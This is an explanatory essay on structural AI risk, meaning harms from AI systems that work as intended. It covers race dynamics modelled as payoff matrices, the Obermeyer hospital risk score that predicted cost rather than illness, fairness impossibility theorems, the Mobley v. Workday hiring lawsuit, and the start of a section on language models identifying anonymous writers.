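# How AI systems that work as intended can still harm society: unequal outcomes, lost privacy, environmental costs and nuclear instability

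## What it means for a system to work as intended and still cause harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do exactly what its makers and users want and still leave a society worse off. A company can cut its costs with software that pushes part of those costs onto its neighbours. A government can build a system that finds a rival's hidden missiles, which gives that rival a reason to fire early in a crisis. Both systems work as intended, and the people behind them need not have intended any harm. Researchers in AI policy call this danger *structural risk*, the risk of harm from the incentives and circumstances a technology creates or encounters, even without accident or misuse.

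"Accident" and "misuse" have fairly settled meanings in the field. *Accident risk* is the risk of harm from a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. *Misuse risk* is the risk of harm from someone using a system for an unethical purpose, such as faking a video of a politician. Public debate about AI mostly concerns these two, understandably, since both are easy to picture and have an obvious remedy (better engineering for accidents, and keeping the tool from people who would misuse it). *What we're missing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this focus to a gap in *The Coal Question*, in which the economist William Stanley Jevons worried that coal would run out. Because he expected shortages to cause trouble first, Jevons never considered what would happen if supplies lasted, which might have led him to signs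 of climate change.

### The meaning of "aligned"

AI researchers call a system *aligned* when its behavior fits what somebody wants, but they disagree about who that somebody is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gave a panel of AI experts a definition of misalignment that allows more than one answer. A system counts as misaligned if it behaves unethically or works against what people want or value, above all the people who built it or use it. Some researchers mean humanity as a whole, and a system that leaves most people worse off fails that standard almost automatically. On this reading, an aligned system cannot harm society.

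Others use "intended" to mean only what the people who build or run the system intend. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took this view in a discussion beneath Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a blog post on existential risk ("x-risk"). He wrote that an AI either does things its designers specifically intended or does things they never wanted. His example of an intended disaster was a war in which each country's generals want their AI to help them win, even if enemies and bystanders die. Both systems comply and together kill everyone, which Byrnes would call neither an accident nor misuse.

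From here on, an "aligned" system is one that does what its developer or user intends, whether or not it serves everyone its use affects. This narrower sense separates a technical question from an ethical and political one. Engineers can test whether a system does what its operators want, but no test of the system will settle whether what they want is good for everyone else. Using the wider sense, in which an aligned system must also serve everyone affected, can point people to the wrong remedy. If a firm's software saves it money at its neighbours' expense, calling the software misaligned implies that an engineer should fix it, when the firm doesn't want it fixed.

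This definition is imprecise in some cases. Krueger replied to Byrnes that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications, and that it would be odd to say the designers of the warring systems intended everyone's death, which seems right. A developer and a user may also want different things from the same product. But the imprecision hardly matters for the many structural harms that are side effects of something the developer could have explicitly requested.

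### What accident and misuse leave out

The structural view entered AI policy through *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article for the national security site Lawfare. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people who think in terms of accident and misuse look only at the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that went wrong. This focus leads to remedies that also address only the last step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, so there are more places to intervene.

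Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause the war and to widen it. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide on mobilisation quickly, and to mobilise completely or not at all. A government that feared attack could not call up a few divisions as a precaution and wait. The trains ran as their planners intended, and many scholars argue that many of the decisions that led to war were defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered. The example therefore shows only that a technology can do great damage while it works and nobody abuses it, which is all they need it to show.

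Zwetsloot and Dafoe then ask how AI might change the situations in which people act, so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to do something costly or dangerous. For example, AI might make defence hard to tell from attack, create a trade-off between private gain and public harm, or make a competition look as if the winner will take everything. Many computer security analysts worry that AI will strengthen attackers more than defenders, which would give every state more reason to break into its rivals' networks before a crisis and to escalate quickly once one begins. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list several other possible changes, including the loss of a state's *second-strike capability* (its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack), the displacement of workers, the erosion of privacy and the growth of monopolies where AI favours big companies.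 They argue that AI could correctly be said to have raised the risk of a war that began because one side feared for its deterrent, even if no AI was used in the fighting.

Circumstances can also shape how machines are built, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate with a fatal crash. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed a brittle vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of later investigations, the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was still an accident, since nobody wanted the car to hit anyone, so it is a poor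 example of an aligned system doing harm. However, it does show how market pressure can influence engineering decisions.

Recent papers apply similar ideas from the study of industrial disasters to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a standard measure of a model's accuracy, borrows from safety science the distinction between a loss and a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to a loss and exists before one happens. Uber's disabled brake was a hazard even on drives that ended safely. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three technological disasters to argue that an AI company can complete all its safety processes and still drift toward failure, without negligence or malice. Because this argument rests on historical parallels, it gives reason to look for such drift but does not measure it.

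To tell whether a harm has a structural cause or a guilty party, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining that one agent had acted differently while everything else stayed the same. If the harm would have been much less likely had the malicious user stayed honest, or had the engineer been more patient and careful, the ordinary language of misuse or accident fits. If the risk would have been roughly the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

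This one-agent test is hard to apply because the answer depends on whether one asks about a single crash or about the risk across an industry over several years. At Uber, one obstinate manager might have kept the brake enabled and saved a life that day. But the career worries and the competitors would have remained, so the next manager might still have given in. The test is much more informative about risk across the industry than about a single crash.

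### Costs for outsiders, and races that nobody wins

One idea economists use to explain how reasonable people produce a bad result together is the *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. When a coal-fired power station sells electricity, for example, people downwind breathe the smoke even though they had no part in the sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the idea to AI companies, which have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that fall on third parties and are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, points out that a company that leaves its environmental costs to others has lower expenses, and so has an advantage over competitors that pay their own.

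In a *collective action problem*, each actor's best choice leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would. Suppose two rival firms, A and B, must each decide whether to adopt a new AI system at once or test it properly first. The numbers below measure how well each firm does, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

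If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by adopting. If B adopts, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by adopting. Adopting is one point better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both adopt and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Neither firm has made a mistake, and neither would gain from changing its decision alone. If A held back out of conscience, it would fall from 2 to 1, B would rise to 4, and the untested system would still be on the market.

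A regulator could help by imposing a fine, *f*, on any firm that adopts early. An early adopter would then get 4 − *f* if its rival waits and 2 − *f* if its rival also adopts early, so waiting is the better choice in both cases if *f* exceeds 1. Both firms would then wait, pay no fine and get 3 each instead of 2, so both have reason to welcome the regulator.

Repeating the choice can also encourage restraint. Suppose that each firm values a point in the next round at *d* points now (with *d* between 0 and 1), and that each holds back until its rival adopts, then adopts in every later round. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Adopting first is worth 4 once and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when *d* is ½ or more. Patient firms can therefore deter each other from adopting, but a firm that expects the current round to decide the whole contest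 will place little value on later ones.

If customers shun untested products, so that the payoff from adopting alone falls from 4 to 2.5, each firm does best by matching its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and adopting if the rival adopts. Its choice then depends on what it expects the rival to do. This is one way to understand the caveat in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the rewards of reliability can all change the outcome. The payoffs in the matrix are assumptions, and whether real AI developers face similar ones is an empirical question. People talk about "races" with more confidence than the evidence supports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk *may* face a competitive disadvantage, and it describes the evidence on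 the long-term effect of developers' voluntary measures as limited.

Externalities and collective action problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. The matrix shows payoffs for only the two firms. If each firm received 3.5 instead of 2 when both adopt, the firms would no longer have a collective action problem. Both would adopt and prosper, and any damage would fall on other people. An agreement between the firms can end a race that hurts them both, but it doesn't protect outsiders whom the firms are willing to harm. Those outsiders need a law, a tax or a right to sue.

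Inside a country, legislatures and courts can supply these things, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that regulators often lack money and expertise. No authority above countries can do the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. His reasoning is the same as A's in the right-hand column. States have escaped such traps before, at least for a while, and the two writers give the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer as examples.

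### A class of risks or a way of looking

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone think "structural" describes more a way of looking at risk than a kind of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) argues that any risk has some structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" should get. It does make sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger, and whether changing them would reduce it more than some other measure would. The Uber crash, for example, involved both bad incentives and some incompetence, so classifying it under only one of them would leave out part of the cause.

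This objection applies less to the original article than to some later uses of it, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a structural *perspective* to use alongside those of accident and misuse. Other writers turned it into a separate category of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, lists structural risks with accident and misuse as a third kind for organisations to manage. Clarke and Whittlestone accept a category of risks where structural causes are especially important, provided one admits that its boundaries are vague. They also accept that some dangers, such as the loss of second-strike capability, need neither malice nor incompetence. It is useful to have a name for those dangers, but it would be unwise to put a percentage on the category.

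Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, classifies the causes of harm by what comes first. In *antecedent structural causes*, an existing norm or pressure makes an AI hazard more likely. For example, a developer in a race releases a model before testing it thoroughly, or the software norm of sharing code gives a powerful model to people who can strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. In *antecedent AI system causes*, the system comes first and alters society. Kilian's main example is social media algorithms that choose what people see and may gradually make their tastes more predictable and more extreme. These two categories follow Clarke's earlier division quite closely. Kilian adds *deleterious feedback loops*, in which each step provokes the next. He writes that all parties thought unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable before Germany turned to it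 in the First World War, and that its first use led all sides to take it up.

The loops are the useful addition, because a matrix with fixed payoffs cannot represent a contest in which each move changes the value of the next. The other boundaries are less clear. Kilian classifies the use of an AI system to design a bioweapon under AI system causes, though most people would call that misuse. He concedes that sorting causes this way is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. His classification is best read as a guide to the order of events rather than as a way to mark off a separate set of harms. His claim about social media also rests partly on what is "widely believed".

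*Systemic risk* is easily confused with structural risk, which is defined by where a harm comes from rather than how far it spreads. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" for risks from the most capable general-purpose models whose effects are large enough to matter for public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) used that definition to sort 86 academic documents into 13 categories of risk, including environmental damage, the concentration of power and the loss of control over a rogue system. A rogue system that shut down a continent's power grid would be a systemic risk but not a structural one, because the harm would be widespread but come from an accident.

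### Side effects and blame

Krueger objects to the word "accident." He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without properly accounting for the externalities, unless regulation stops them. When something then goes wrong, calling it an accident implies that nobody could have foreseen it, though some of the people involved almost certainly did. In his words, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He also objects to "misuse," because it implies that someone intended the harm. He thinks hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

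Several readers disagreed with Krueger about what "accident" means in English. Engineers speak of industrial accidents that everyone could see coming. Air crash investigators use the word for any unplanned loss, and Jimmy Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Another reader agreed with Krueger, saying that people who work in road safety are dropping the word because it sounds like an excuse. Much of this disagreement is about connotations, but it still matters what people knew about the harm. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists the distinctions lawyers make: intent, *oblique intent* (a side effect the person knew would follow), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance the person should have known about), and accident (harm that nobody could have expected the person to foresee). With an aligned system, the behaviour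 is intended, and the question is how much its owner knew about the consequences. A company that could not have foreseen a harm at first may become more culpable just by learning about it from the news.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that calling a harm "structural" excuses the people responsible. He said that everyone calls the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blames Boeing, whereas calling the problem structural sounds as if no person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but said that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them toward less care.

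The one-agent test is open to this abuse. "If we hadn't built it, someone else would have" is a claim that the risk would stay the same if one agent behaved differently, and it is convenient for a developer to believe. Even if the claim is true about the level of risk, it shows only where a remedy would work, not who behaved badly or who should pay. Some agents can also lobby for or against rules that would make restraint profitable, and they are responsible for that too.

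### How experts rank the harms

Most earlier surveys asked about AI as a whole, and few compared one AI risk with another. Saeri and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see each other's ratings and reasons and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Each expert rated the severity of only those of the 24 risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations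 make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it.

Several of the 24 risks can arise without a malfunction or malicious intent, including the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Under business as usual, power centralisation ranked fourth by mean severity, with a score of 3.47 out of 5 and an 18.0% chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first at 3.49. Across all fields, 23.5% of experts named power centralisation among the three risks that worried them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

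In the scenario with mitigations, only five risks kept a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). Saeri and colleagues attribute much of this persistence to structural causes, citing the experts' remarks about economies of scale in computing and self-reinforcing advantages. That may be right, but competitive dynamics, the survey's name for the kind of race in the matrix above, fell from 16.6% to 7%. If structural causes made risks persist in general, we would expect that figure to have stayed high. The panel seems to have thought that ordinary policy can do a lot about a race but less about who ends up with the gains.

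These percentages are averages of personal belief, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 66 for inequality and 80 for power centralisation. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. A loss of $100 billion across the world economy in five years is also a far lower threshold for "catastrophic" than a million deaths, so an expert could rate inequality as catastrophic on financial losses alone. I would not read much into the difference between 11% and 12%, or treat either number as a forecast. It is safer to conclude only that people who study these harms rank them alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

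The panel also rated who is responsible for dealing with each risk, which bears on Shah's worry. For nearly all of the risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings. Members of the public who live with the effects mostly got 2 or 3, although the panel judged them to be among the most vulnerable. Evidently, people can explain a harm by incentives and still name who ought to act. Saeri and colleagues fear that developers' caution and government oversight may weaken together, because competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and also tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules.

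## A hospital risk score that predicted costs and passed over sicker patients

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients who will benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used products and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The software did not use race, and it accurately predicted what its maker had built it to predict. The result was a *disparate outcome*, a systematic difference in what a decision procedure gives different groups, whether or not anyone intended it.

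### Spending as a stand-in for need

Outside researchers rarely see how commercial software works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs, the prediction target and the patients' later medical records. Their data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, to produce a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

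Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. If the score measured need, they would have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings. Their diabetes was more severe, and the gap was large enough to imply a 30% difference in mortality, according to an estimate that Obermeyer and colleagues took from other studies.

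The cause was the *label*, the quantity a model learns to predict. The maker had chosen total medical spending, which the score predicted almost equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient needed more illnesses to reach the same predicted cost. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and that distrust and doctors' prejudice also reduce the care Black patients receive. Their data cannot show how much each of these contributes.

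Spending seemed a reasonable thing to predict because insurers record it for every patient, sicker people cost more on average, and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. To see how much this choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

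| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected group accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so switching would be worse for a hospital that only wants to find its most expensive patients.

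The paper also reports a much larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in the Black share of automatically selected patients. This comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They used the patients' actual health, which no model would have in advance, so the figure measures the size of the gap and is a poor forecast of what new software would achieve.

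Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but their review did very little to correct the flawed score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

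Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the maker and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### A bad target or a bad situation

This case can be read as a design mistake. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls it a well-known example of *label bias*, in which the recorded quantity that a model learns differs systematically from what its users care about. The repair fits this reading, since changing the label gave a much better result with the same inputs and training process. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test fits it too, because a different choice by one company would have spared many of its customers'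 patients. Whether the score was aligned is also debatable, because it predicted spending, as its developer intended, but its stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs.

On the structural reading, the mistake matters most because it was common. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools. Developers who wanted to do well in such comparisons had good reason to predict cost. Predicting it more accurately would not have helped, because the gap between need and spending existed before the software did. If this algorithm's developer had chosen a different target, patients elsewhere would still have been scored on predicted cost.

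The structural reading better explains why so many competent developers made the same choice, but it is less convincing about the remedy. This developer does not seem to have been under much competitive pressure, since it began a repair after talking with some academics, with no regulator involved and no obvious loss of business. The main obstacle was apparently that nobody had compared the scores with patients' illness. Obermeyer and colleagues admit that other developers may be less cooperative. A new label also changes who gets into the programme, but the unequal care that produced the unequal spending continues.

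### Why fairness measures conflict

Changing the label also does not settle what a fair score would be. Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.20 for White patients. When needs differ between groups, several reasonable measures of fairness conflict, even if the score predicts illness instead of cost.

The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because four quantities constrain one another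 within any group:

- the base rate *p*, the share of the group who have the outcome (who reoffend, say, or who need extra care);
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome;
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses;
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags.

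In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. These correct flags make up a fraction PPV of all flags, so there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 0.5 and the other with 0.2.

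| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 93 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of true cases in both. Yet someone without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. This ratio depends only on the base rates, so a better tool shrinks the gap without changing the ratio. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, for example, the false positive rates are 10% and 2.5%, which is still four to one. The disparity disappears only when the tool makes no false positives.

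Among the 6,150 defendants in the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, those rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white ones. But the reoffending rates may themselves be unreliable. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that crime statistics also reflect how closely the police watch a group, which would make recorded crime another poor proxy, in this case for actual crime.

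Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It covers three conditions on the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. *Calibration within groups* means that, in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. *Balance for the positive class* means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the negative class* requires the same for people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or the predictions are perfect.

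To prove this, let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. If the groups have different base rates, both can satisfy the equation only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. The proof applies equally to a judge or doctor who estimates risks without a computer.

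### Replies to the theorem

Exact equality may be unnecessary. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect, but "nearly" allows some deviation. Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that the conflict eases gradually as the requirements loosen. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tried to measure how much deviation is enough. They found many workable combinations when PPV, FPR and FNR could each differ between groups by up to five percentage points, as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points.

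They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets. For employment in New York, where rates across four racial groups ranged from 42% to 50%, a fair selection existed at every size they tried. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the rates were 27% among rural students and 9% among urban ones, none existed. These results are encouraging when the differences between groups are modest, but Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to search for their selections, so they did not show that a developer could train a model to find a fair selection before the outcomes are known.

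Another reply, in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), is to require calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions based on them. Both requirements can be met together, but Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, a "yes" will be more likely to be correct for one group than for the other.

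In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness, because a plainly fair and optimal predictor can violate all of them except calibration, even when base rates are equal. In his example, people in two rooms hold biased coins. Half the coins in room A have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while the chances in room B are 60% and 40%, so half of each room should get heads. The best predictor reads each coin's true chance and predicts heads when it exceeds 50%. Among the people who get tails, it will have wrongly predicted heads for 10% in room A and 40% in room B. It is hard to see how this is unfair to anyone in room B, since the coins there are simply harder to predict.

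A reply that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in summary accepts the coin example but denies that the argument applies to most automated decision systems in use today. Hedden himself separates a prediction from what people do with it, and people can use a fair prediction to carry out an unfair policy.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises calibration, the one measure that Hedden does not reject. Hu disputes the claim, often made in its defence, that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" for a Black person and a white person. Each person also belongs to many other groups, such as those defined by age, income or neighbourhood, and a score calibrated by race may be badly miscalibrated for some of them. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because the people an imperfect one gets wrong could themselves be counted as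 a group. The hospital score shows a more basic limit. It was well calibrated by race for spending, but that did not show whether it found the patients who needed care.

When choosing among these measures, it helps to ask which mistake does more harm, though no formula can settle the choice. A false positive in court can take away a person's freedom. In a care programme, being flagged is a benefit, so the worse mistake is to miss someone who needs help. A hospital therefore has good reason to watch the false negative rate most closely.

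### One model, many employers

These measures all judge one decision-maker at a time, but a different harm appears when many decision-makers use the same model. Imagine ten employers who each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions were independent, an applicant who tried all ten would have a one in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten used the same score with the same cut-off, they would reject the same people, and the chance would be one in two. An audit of any single employer would find nothing unusual, because each would still reject half of its applicants.

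Even partial sharing makes refusal everywhere much more likely. If six of the ten employers use the common score and four decide independently, the chance is one in 32, more than thirty times the original figure. The harm is an externality, because employers get cheaper screening while rejected applicants lose the second opinion that another employer would have given them. The same could happen to a patient who changes hospitals if the new one uses the same risk score.

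This arithmetic exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Human recruiters are not independent either, because they tend to like the same degrees and dislike the same career gaps, and employers who share software can still set different cut-offs. Shared software is also easier to correct. The maker of the hospital score could check it on 3.7 million patients and work on one correction for all its customers, whereas no one could retrain thousands of prejudiced recruiters so quickly.

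### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is now considering a claim of this kind. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 of his applications to employers that used its hiring systems had all failed. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts how a rejection that arrived in the middle of a weekend night convinced him that no person was reading his applications. The timing is weak evidence by itself, since a company can schedule an email after a person has decided.

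In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent, but she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. It was open to applicants aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by the applicants' lawyers. More than 15,000 people joined. In September 2026 the applicants also asked the court to certify classes for age, sex, disability and race, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. They argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide once for everybody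 whether the tools discriminate, according to lawyers at Duane Morris in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday denies that the case concerns a single shared model. It says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to enable them and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. According to Workday, the applicants' statements describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

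The comparison between employers cannot show whether a feature changed the *rate* of rejection. It relies on statements from people who joined a lawsuit over rejections, and they will mostly report rejections whichever software the employer used. Workday's point about the applicants' expert witness is stronger. The expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. The court has made no finding either way, and Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

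Workday has also told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits such as race and age. The hospital score ignored race too, so this assurance does little to show that the software treats applicants fairly. Lin has declined to dismiss a claim that the software filters people by "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which could count against someone who has been ill.

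### The law on unintended discrimination

Mobley's case depends on *disparate impact*, a legal theory that lets applicants win by showing that a practice produces significantly worse outcomes for a protected group, without proving that anyone intended it. The theory suits cases about aligned systems, because their owners can usually deny bad intent truthfully. In 2025, however, President Trump issued an executive order against its use. One of the Duane Morris lawyers describes the order as outlawing the theory at least in actions by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The order binds agencies but cannot repeal a statute, so private applicants can still sue. In practice, this shifts enforcement from the government to rejected applicants, who must find lawyers and obtain a company's data.

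States can fill some of the gap. The applicants are also suing under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and Lin rejected Workday's argument that anti-discrimination law should not apply when its software is used outside California. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. It also reports that a New York City law on hiring tools carries penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation. Both claims come from a small news site, and the laws may turn out to be narrower than reported.

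The European Union's AI Act places more of the burden on developers, and at an earlier stage. It classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Once the duties for that class take effect, developers will have to examine their training data for possible biases and state their assumptions about what the data measure. The second duty is more relevant to the hospital score, because its spending records were accurate. If the developer had been required to write down the assumption that spending measures need, they might have checked it.

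## Language models that identify people from ordinary data

The hospital score harmed patients because spending was a poor measure of illness. A correct prediction can also do harm if it reveals something a person meant to keep private. *Large language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read scattered remarks and work out who probably wrote them, even when each remark is harmless by itself, the writer published it willingly, and the model does exactly what its user asked.

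### How a few facts single out a person

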